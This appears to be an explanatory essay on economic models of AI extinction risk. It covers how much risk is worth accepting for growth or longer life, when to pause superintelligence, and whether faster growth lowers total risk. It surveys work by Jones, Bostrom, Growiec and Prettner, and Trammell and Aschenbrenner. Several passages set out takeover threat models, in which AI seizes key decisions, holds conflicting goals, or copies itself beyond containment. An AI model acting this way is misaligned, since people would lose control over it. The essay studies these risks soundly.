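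How much a planner values larger populations can change the result just as much. harsimony assumes that AI raises population growth from 1 percent to 2 percent a year and finds an extinction-risk cutoff of 52 percent when each additional person counts equally. The cutoff falls to 36 percent if the value of population rises only with its logarithm, and to 8 percent if it levels off more sharply.

harsimony also asks what would happen to a society that used such cutoffs repeatedly. In Jones's example with fixed births, a planner is indifferent to a 50 percent risk each time life expectancy doubles. After ten such gambles, life expectancy would be more than 100,000 years, but humanity would have less than one chance in a thousand of being there to enjoy it. Cowen refused a similar bet on the galaxy even at odds slightly in his favour.

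### The missing option of waiting

Every cutoff in Jones's second model comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. In the low-discount case, the death rate without AI stays at 1 percent a year forever. If ordinary medicine would halve that rate within a century without AI, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 falls from 91 percent to about 39 percent.

The option of postponing AI changes the answer even more. Suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. In the low-discount model, that risk is just acceptable if the only alternative is never building AI. But waiting a year would be better than building it now if the delay lowered the risk by just over 0.01 percentage points. A planner who accepts the 90 percent risk without checking whether a short delay would help is making a serious mistake.

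Ord compares this to buying water. Someone dying of thirst might rationally pay a million dollars for a bottle, but it would be a bad deal if a nearby shop sold one for a dollar. He notes that most leading figures concerned about AI risk want to develop AI more slowly and carefully, and don't usually want to abandon it. A high cutoff is therefore an argument against a permanent ban, but it gives little reason to oppose a pause.

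### Growth and danger from the same source

Jones assumes that humanity gets the benefits of AI for certain if it survives the initial danger. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out a series of separate steps. The first is whether transformative AI arrives at all, with probability p₁. It may then take over the most important decisions in business, politics and war (p₂), have goals that conflict with human flourishing (p₃) or start with good goals but later go wrong in a way that nobody can correct (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

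p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

They argue that explosive growth requires the takeover. If people still made the important decisions, they would slow the economy, and competition would push companies and governments to hand those decisions to machines. They expect growth of about 1.75 percent a year without a takeover. With one, output could eventually grow 20 to 30 percent a year, which is their estimate of how fast computing hardware has grown.

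Two scenarios with a similar risk of catastrophe can therefore differ greatly in the chance of explosive growth under an AI that stays friendly. If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent and the chance of such growth is only 6 percent. If AI is certain to arrive and 80 percent likely to take over, but p₃ and p₄ are only 10 percent each, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent and the chance of such growth is 65 percent. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers only as illustrations, since nobody has surveyed experts about the separate steps.

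Once AI has taken over, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the first of these worlds and 19 percent in the second. Even the lower figure is well above Jones's cutoff of 7 percent for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2, though it is below his cutoff of about 30 percent when AI also halves the death rate. The gamble would be much better if people could keep control of an explosively growing economy, because growth would no longer require accepting the risk of a takeover.

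The danger may also continue after the takeover. Growiec and Prettner consider risks from pollution, weapons and a loss of human purpose, which build up as the economy grows. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so extinction eventually becomes certain. Faster growth then makes the future shorter as well as richer. Jones's model excludes this effect because it treats the risk as a one-time event.

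Growiec and Prettner compare welfare across utility curvatures from 0.7 to 2 and discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent. When utility is bounded, their planner would spend a great deal to reduce extinction risk and, in some cases where the risk cannot be eliminated, would prefer not to develop transformative AI. Only unbounded utility can reverse that preference, and even then the planner would spend large sums on safety. In a LessWrong summary of the paper, Growiec calls the justified spending "really massive".

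Growiec and Prettner warn that economists estimate curvature partly from how people spread their spending over time, and that those choices may be weak evidence of how much extinction risk humanity should accept. This warning applies to Jones too. Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders and AI executives to make the actual decision. They suspect that these people are unusually willing to take risks, or may feel forced by competition.

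### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

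The estimate assumes that money can remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which it can't. His rule for the share of income to spend, s, is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × Ṽ.

Here, δ is the remaining risk, Ṽ is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

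In his main case, which counts only people alive today, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years on reducing extinction risk from AI. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Also counting as many future people as are alive today raises the main-case figure to 29.5 percent.

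These percentages seem too high even by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for a decade would cost each American about $134,000, and in his main case it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. That is about $41 million per life saved, four times the value he uses. The March 2025 draft appears to mix units, measuring spending in decades of GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption. If it used years for both, spending in the main case would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent, or 0.8 percent counting the additional future people.

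Jones suggests in his slides that spending $100 billion to reduce extinction risk, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, would be easy to justify. If each life is valued at $10 million, the money is well spent if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000, counting only Americans now alive. Jones thinks AI companies spend too little on safety because they don't bear the risk they impose on everyone else, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

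### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones's cutoffs leave out the other dangers that AI might remove. If people without AI faced a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from something else, and AI eliminated that risk, the cutoff for 10 percent growth at a curvature of 2 would double to about 10 percent. The models also treat every future as at least as good as death, so they can't represent an AI that keeps people alive in misery.

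In Jones's model, the death of 10 percent of the population is exactly as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says their view could lead to more conservative cutoffs for acceptable risk.

The two are equal partly because the population in his model never recovers from a loss. If a tenth of all people died, every later generation would also be a tenth smaller, which is the same average loss as a 10 percent chance of extinction. In reality, survivors can have more children. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that reproduction can partly or fully make up for the risk of individual deaths, but nothing can make up for extinction. Extinction would eliminate the entire long-run future, while separate deaths would eliminate only a small part of it if the population returned to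 its earlier path within a century or two.

Giving extinction extra weight lowers every cutoff. One way to do this is to count extinction as a loss equal to the whole value of the future without AI, on top of the lives lost. At a curvature of 2, this lowers the cutoff for 10 percent growth from 4.9 percent to 2.5 percent, and the cutoff with halved mortality from 29 percent to 17 percent.

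## When waiting for safer AI is worth it

To decide how long to work on safety before launching AI, a planner needs to weigh how fast the risk of launching falls during the wait against how much people lose each year by waiting.

### The point at which to stop waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarizes a minimal model of this choice that Damon Binder set out in 2021. The model compares the transition risk of launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with the state risk, which is the ongoing risk from dangers such as nuclear war that the AI could help prevent. Binder's rule is to wait until the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch no longer exceeds the yearly state risk. If that chance is growing by 1 percent a year and the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, another year of safety work is worthwhile.

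Let p be the probability that launching causes a catastrophe and m the yearly loss from waiting. The chance of getting through both a wait of t years and the launch is

(1 − p) × e^(−mt).

Suppose safety work lowers p at a continuous rate k. Waiting slightly longer then adds k × p to the chance of a safe launch and loses m × (1 − p) to the dangers of the meantime. The two are equal when

p = m / (m + k).

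While the launch risk is above this threshold, waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to the threshold, it is time to launch.

For example, the launch risk might start at 30 percent and fall at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. The loss from waiting, m, depends on whose interests count. The average person alive today has about 40 years left and so faces roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. For someone who counts only existing people, m is therefore 0.025, and the threshold is 0.025/0.225, or 11 percent. The launch risk falls to that threshold in about five years.

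On an impersonal view, m is the background risk of extinction. If m is 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent a century, the threshold is 0.5 percent and the wait is about 20 years.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance that a person alive today reaches a safe launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 11% | 79% | 89% |
| 10 | 4% | 75% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 60% | 97% |
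| 40 | 0.01% | 37% | 96% |

Both views favor waiting five years. They differ on waiting another fifteen, because that raises humanity's chances by nine points but lowers the average living person's by 18.

How much the two views disagree depends mostly on k, the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. If k is only 2 percent a year, the threshold for existing people is 56 percent, so launching immediately is best for them when the risk is 30 percent. On the impersonal view, the threshold is 4.8 percent and the wait is 92 years, by which time nearly everyone now alive would be dead. If k is a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, the wait is two and a half years for existing people and under six years on the impersonal view, so the choice of view hardly matters.

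Cutting the background hazard a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent a year, would only roughly double the impersonal wait, from 20 years to 43, because by then the launch risk would be so small that further waiting could reduce it very little. The danger that a pause becomes permanent matters more. If a pause has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming permanent each year, and that would lose nearly the whole future, m rises to 0.6 percent, and the best plan is to launch after about 12 years at a risk of 2.9 percent.

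### The surgery analogy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) works out the case for existing people in much more detail. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live only a few more months. The operation might be fatal, but if it succeeds, the patient would gain many more years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon can make sense, but each month of waiting carries its own chance of a fatal heart attack.

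Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it, because ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

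(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97.1 percent.

The 97 percent cutoff assumes medicine that comes close to abolishing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if those lives were also twice as good. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year also lowers the cutoff, from 97 percent to 44 percent. At that rate, a person with 40 years left has the equivalent of 18 undiscounted years ahead, and a person with 1,400 years left has the equivalent of 33.

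Bostrom has since told critics that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He meant only that, on these assumptions, launching at any lower risk lengthens the average life. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, the same defect Ord found in Jones's cutoffs.

### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's next model adds that option. It gives almost the same threshold as the formula above, but the m in the numerator becomes the difference between the death rates before and after the launch, because people who wait still enjoy the years before the launch and would face some risk of death after it too. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 11.1 percent to 10.8 percent.

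*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1 percent | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10 percent | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
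| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, apparently by mistake, since his formula gives 31.)

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. By this reasoning, someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent and that researchers are making almost no progress would launch immediately, which is an uncomfortable result.

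The best date also varies from person to person. In the earlier example, someone with ten years left to live has a threshold of 33 percent and would launch now, while someone with 60 years left would wait almost seven years. Poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom expects them to prefer earlier dates. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier date too. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would strengthen the claims of the young and lengthen the wait considerably. He thinks the view's appeal comes from the frailty and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might cure.

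### Discounting, better lives and aversion to risk

In Bostrom's model of lifespan alone, impatient people have less reason to gamble on launching AI soon, contrary to what one would expect. Most of the benefit of a launch is extra centuries of life, which are worth little when discounted at 3 percent a year, while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight.

Bostrom then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which again moves the launch date earlier. Last, he accounts for people's reluctance to risk their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. He uses a curvature of 0.26 for the value of additional years, a typical estimate from health economics. At that curvature, a person would accept up to a 40 percent chance of death in exchange for doubled years, which still seems like a high risk to take.

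The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, so the last column includes all of them.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Years of life only | With 3 percent discounting | With life twice as good | With aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling 1 percent | launch now | 29 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
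| 50%, falling 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, falling 1 percent | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 80%, falling 10 percent | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

The dates are stable when safety improves by 10 percent a year or more. At 1 percent a year they range from now to several decades from now, so anyone who expects slow progress has little reason to trust any particular date.

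The prospect of a better life after the launch justifies launching earlier, but only up to a point. With a 3 percent discount rate and risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch immediately if the risk is below 15 percent and life afterwards is only as good as today's. That threshold rises to 25 percent if life becomes twice as good, and to no more than 34 percent however good it becomes. The threshold is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life, and waiting improves their odds.

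In this model, the risk that AI kills everyone is still high at the best launch date. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, then under all the assumptions in the last column, the best policy for existing people is to launch when it reaches 21 percent, whether it started at 50 or 80 percent.

### Fast development and a late pause

Safety may not improve at a steady pace. Bostrom argues that researchers will learn fastest just after they have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study it in confinement and use it to help with their work. Before that, they have to guess what it will be like. He expects progress to slow later, once they have solved the easier problems.

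In his main illustration, safety work lowers the risk by 30 percent in the first three and a half months after such a system exists, by another 25 percent over the following year, and by 23 percent over the five years after that. From then on, the risk falls by 2 percent a year. The best pause is 3.6 months if the system starts with a 5 percent risk, 1.3 years if it starts with either 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts with 80 percent. Each pause ends when one of the faster periods of safety progress ends.

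Bostrom also lets the planner choose how quickly to develop the system before any pause. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose development would normally take ten years, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to skip the ten years entirely, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

The advice assumes that hurrying does no harm beyond the loss of some early safety work, and that the developers will stop once they have a system that could make them rich or powerful. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which would leave any one of them little time to pause alone. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

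Safety tests would help if developers used the results to decide when to launch. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but riskier systems fail tests more often. The best policy is then to base the launch date on test results rather than fix it in advance. In the main illustration, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. When safety improves faster in the middle years, testing shortens the pause by two years, because systems that keep passing can launch early.

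All of this advice is for existing people. With the same schedule of safety progress, but a loss from waiting of 0.1 percent a year for the background risk of extinction, the best pauses are far longer:

| Risk when the system becomes available | Best pause for existing people | Best pause on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 20 percent | 1.3 years | 33 years |
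| 50 percent | 1.3 years | 78 years |

The case for rushing to the point where the pause begins also disappears. A year of ordinary development lowers the risk by 5 percent, whereas a year near the end of these long pauses lowers it by only 2 percent. Someone prepared to wait decades would have no reason to skip the earlier years, which reduce the risk more.

### The choice of view

Bostrom restricts *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to the person-affecting view and postpones the impersonal analysis, so the paper does not reverse his 2003 conclusion that safety should come before speed. He restates that conclusion in a footnote.

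In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that this restriction works as a "deniability clause", because readers will take away a case for rushing while Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying that he only worked out what one view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if the postponed half of the analysis might come too late to matter.

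Bostrom told critics who made similar complaints that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the final word. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible ethics, like one party in a parliament, so it is worth knowing what it recommends. He pointed out that his earlier papers examined the impersonal view in the same one-sided way. He also granted that people might well quote the paper carelessly.

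This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it is less useful for choosing a launch date, because even a modest concern for future generations changes the answer. In the example at the start of this section, a person alive today has a 79 percent chance of reaching a safe launch if it comes after five years. If people would give up a tenth of that chance, about eight percentage points, for the sake of everyone who might live later, they could wait 13 years instead of five, and the launch risk would fall from 11 percent to 2 percent.

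Bostrom and his critics disagree about how much people care about the future. The critics point to rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries and to climate policies designed with the coming decades in mind. Bostrom replies that governments spend far less on these things than on the comfort of present voters, and leave large debts to later generations. The evidence on both sides is about small sacrifices, so it doesn't show what people would choose if the alternative were extinction.

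Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures only how long and how well people live, when people want other things too, such as a future for humanity. He suspects that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, most would think the question mad. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but only for relatives who are already alive. He argues that this concern roughly cancels out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents'.

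Häggström also points out that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, which Bostrom's paper does not mention. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks may go too far, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. When another critic complained that Bostrom had replaced the patient with a social planner, Bostrom replied that the real decision would probably not come from an ideally legitimate process, and that the useful question was how people could influence it at the margin. That may be realistic, but in saying so he concedes that the surgery analogy fails on consent.

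Another critic used the model to compare two plans. In the first, launching superintelligence is certain to kill 30 percent of people, chosen at random, and gives everyone else 1,400 years of life. In the second, the launch has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone. Each person faces the same odds under both plans. Most people would call the first monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who can have descendants, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the second is worse. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that the first plan also creates extreme inequality between those who live and those who die. These replies explain why someone might object more strongly to the first plan, but they don't make the second any safer.

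### Life extension without superintelligence

The analogy with surgery assumes that the patient has no other treatment. Critics objected that ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of today's AI, might slow ageing within the lifetimes of many people now alive. Bostrom's main tables leave this possibility out.

If medicine had already lowered death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, a longer pause would be worthwhile. With a 50 percent risk when the system becomes available, the best pause in his main illustration would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 15 years if people discounted the future at 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent. Even if the medicine did not exist yet, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years. Most of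 them could expect to live that long, and their risk of dying during the wait would be no higher than it is over ten years now.

He doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, and the results are sensitive to that likelihood. If each person had a one in five chance of getting it without superintelligence, and would then also live 1,400 years, average remaining life without superintelligence would rise from 40 years to 312. The cutoff in his simplest model would drop from 97 percent to 78 percent. In the example at the start of this section, halving the yearly death rate would lengthen the best wait for existing people from five years to eight.

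Bostrom agreed with his critics that progress against ageing would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He also agreed about cryonics, which means freezing bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for it. He thinks progress against ageing has been slow so far. If AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, he sees that as another reason for any pause to come after such AI exists.

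Death rates could also rise during the pause, because AI that falls short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, since new treatments need years of trials. If death rates doubled, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about 7 months.

### Pauses in Jones's growth model

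The benefits Bostrom counts come mainly from longer lives. Tom Houlden used Jones's model, in which a society can switch a dangerous AI on and off, to ask what a pause is worth when growth is the only benefit. In Houlden's version, the AI raises growth from 2 percent to 30 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year it runs. A six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

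The pause is worthwhile only if people gain a lot from becoming very rich and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In the best case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent. In the unfavorable cases, the six-month delay in growth lowers that value by up to about 0.4 percent. Because each year of running the AI is less dangerous after a pause, the society always runs it for at least as long as it would have otherwise, and so uses some of the safety gain for more growth.

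Houlden then let the society choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. The longest pauses he reported were 5 and 13 years, and for more sharply curved utility no pause was worthwhile. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had sometimes stopped at a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall. New code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed, so the 2024 table is not reliable evidence against pausing when utility is bounded.

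Jones's model of a one-time risk supports the correction. In an example with a curvature of 2, growth of 10 percent with AI and a 4 percent risk of extinction at launch, the risk is just under the cutoff of 4.9 percent. If AI brings only growth, waiting a year is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by at least about 0.12 percentage points, or 3 percent of the original risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the wait has to lower the risk by 0.57 points, or 14 percent of the original risk. So growth alone is a weak reason to hurry, even for someone who discounts the future.

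Houlden notes that his planner knows exactly how dangerous the AI is, so his model leaves out another possible benefit of waiting, the chance to learn more about the danger.

### Slow adoption as a way of learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that does not know whether a new technology is dangerous. Each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Misuse of the new technology might cause a disaster, after which some sectors may be unable to switch back. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as time passes without a disaster.

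Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a disaster at a rate of 20 percent a year. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4 percent after five years without a disaster, and to 1.5 percent after ten. A society that began by using the technology in a few sectors can then extend it to others with more confidence. If it had adopted the technology everywhere in the first year, it would have learned this too late to affect its decision.

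Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A sector that adopts early gains a little output now. But if it can't switch back and a disaster comes ten years later, the damage will depend on the technology's productivity at that point, which will be 1.3 times today's if it grows 3 percent a year and nearly 14 times if it grows 30 percent. Faster growth therefore doesn't always make adoption more urgent, as the simplest form of the growth argument assumes.

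Private firms will adopt AI too quickly, because they collect the profits while other people bear part of the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough, since a disaster would do more harm in some sectors than in others.

How far this applies to extinction depends on whether a dangerous AI would cause smaller harms first. If its failures began with frauds and power cuts, a society that adopted it slowly could see them and stop. But limiting AI to a few sectors offers little protection against a system that can copy itself elsewhere, and the first disaster might kill everyone. In that case, people would have to discover the danger by testing the system before launch.

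All these models have a single planner who is free to wait. Tan writes in *The Suicide Region* that the standard theory of investment under uncertainty also predicts delay when the stakes are this uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI might cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling the race as a game in which each side tries to move first.

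The threshold formula shows roughly how strong that pressure could be. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance each year that a rival will launch first and considers that as bad as extinction. Its m is at least 10 percent, so with safety improving at 20 percent a year, it would launch at any risk below 33 percent. For humanity as a whole, the threshold in the same example was 0.5 percent.

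## Whether faster growth lowers the total risk of extinction

The models of when to launch AI treat the background risk of extinction as fixed, but Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it depends on growth. In a draft he announced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), while a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that growth can make each year more dangerous but also shortens the dangerous period, so humanity is more likely to survive in the long run. If he is right, someone who cares only about survival should still want faster growth.

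Aschenbrenner revised the argument in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). He and the economist Philip Trammell, who had supervised the original project, then built a simpler model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The latest version is from December 2025.

### Less time at each dangerous level

The hazard rate is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate summed over all future time, and the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X). A hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for a century adds 0.1 to X, which lowers that chance by about a tenth.

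Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology the world has reached. As long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once. One can therefore add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = sum over all technology levels of (hazard rate at that level × years spent there).

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level and leaves the hazard rate there unchanged. Suppose that at one stage small groups can engineer deadly viruses but nobody can yet detect an outbreak quickly, and the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year. Passing through that stage in 10 years instead of 20 cuts its contribution to X from 0.1 to 0.05. The danger arrives sooner, so people at the time might think progress had made them less safe, but the total risk is lower.

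If the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough, X is finite and any lasting acceleration reduces it. If it doesn't, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration then can't raise the probability of catastrophe, but as Ord pointed out, it could make the catastrophe happen sooner. A permanent acceleration might make X finite.

Permanent stagnation is the worst policy in this model, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would probably end in catastrophe.

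Faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction only if the acceleration lasts. If a boom takes the world to a more dangerous level and a slump then returns it to its old path, the boom adds risk without shortening the dangerous period.

### Why wealth might bring safety

The argument so far gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, and technology seems to have raised it over the past century. Aschenbrenner is optimistic because he considers safety a luxury good. As in Jones's model, as people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra consumption, so they should give up more consumption for safety. Economists had already used this reasoning to explain why pollution might rise as a country industrializes and then fall as it grows rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve.

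In the 2020 version, society chooses how much research to direct towards safety. Existential risk again rises and then falls under what Aschenbrenner calls moderate assumptions. But as Aschenbrenner had acknowledged in the first draft, catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and the returns to research diminish quickly.

The 2024 version replaces this with one equation:

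hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β.

A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes or paying for things like pandemic detection. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard rate if people keep consuming the same share. If they keep consuming the same amount instead, x halves and so does the hazard rate.

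A planner who discounts the future chooses x. While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later the planner starts cutting x, and the hazard rate falls. Utility must be bounded for the hazard rate to fall fast enough to make long-run survival possible. The same assumption made the society in Jones's model reluctant to gamble on AI. If the curvature of utility is 1 or less, utility is unbounded and extinction is certain even under the planner's best policy.

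The simulation uses a curvature of 1.5, with technology growing at 2 percent a year and a discount rate of 2 percent. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks in about 25 years, and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make their graph clear, so these dates are not forecasts. The simulated chance of long-run survival from today is about 65 percent. Less than a tenth of the cumulative risk comes before the peak, because afterwards the hazard rate falls by only about 0.4 percent a year and takes more than 170 years to halve.

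Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate what a ten-year leap in technology would do to the chance of survival. The other results in this table follow from their model:

| Change to the path of all technology | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|
| Growth permanently halved | at most 42% |
| One-year pause | 64.9% |
| No change | 65% |
| Ten-year leap forward | 65.7% |
| Growth permanently doubled | at least 81% |
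| Growth 15 times as fast for 20 years, then normal | at least 87% |

The last row, in which three centuries of ordinary progress happen in two decades, is roughly what AI-driven explosive growth might look like. On these figures, an AI that could produce such growth would improve humanity's chances of survival even if building it carried a one-time extinction risk of up to 25 percent. Someone who accepts this model and wants humanity to survive therefore has a serious reason to build AI.

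Like Jones's cutoffs, that 25 percent figure doesn't account for the option of waiting. Pausing all technology for a year lowers the chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a planner facing a risk as high as 25 percent should wait if a year's delay would reduce that risk by even a tenth of a point.

There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on existential safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that three centuries ago nobody seems to have tried to prevent humanity from destroying itself. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020. That is only about a millionth of world output, but they think it leaves out a lot, such as the consumption people forgo because of safety regulations. The planner in their simulation eventually gives up a far larger share of consumption for safety. Three centuries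 from now, people in the simulation consume only about 3 percent of what they could, though that is still more than ten times what people consume today.

### Risk from the step itself

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilization. If each draw carries a fixed risk, drawing faster brings this transition risk forward without changing the total.

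Issa Rice, commenting on Aschenbrenner's 2019 post, compared the question to whether one should walk or run in the rain. State risk is like falling rain, where running keeps a person drier because it shortens the time outside. A transition risk that doesn't depend on speed is like raindrops hanging motionless in the air, since a person crossing the same distance would hit the same number of them at any speed.

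If the only danger came from transitions, the safest policy would be to stop before the next one and never continue.

Haste may also make the steps themselves more dangerous, for example if engineers begin a second experiment before they have learned from the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ. If society's safety effort does not change, moving through a range of technology s times as fast multiplies the transition risk by

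s^(ζ − 1).

Speed doesn't affect the risk when ζ is 1. Doubling the speed doubles the risk when ζ is 2 and lowers it by about 30 percent when ζ is 0.5.

In theory, safety policy can make faster growth reduce risk. Consider a planner who has already begun giving up consumption for safety, with a ζ of 2 and the curvature and β from the simulation. Briefly doubling the speed of growth would quadruple the yearly hazard rate if the planner did not respond. The planner instead cuts consumption by 43 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts, which limits the rise in the hazard rate to about a third. Because that stretch of growth also takes half as long, its total risk falls by a third. Few governments would be willing to cut consumption that much.

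The reduction in risk also depends on one safety measure protecting against several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses costs the same whether two laboratories are doing dangerous research or ten, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their equation gives too much weight to measures like monitoring, and they don't consider it a thorough study of transition risk.

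### The growth rate with the lowest risk

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

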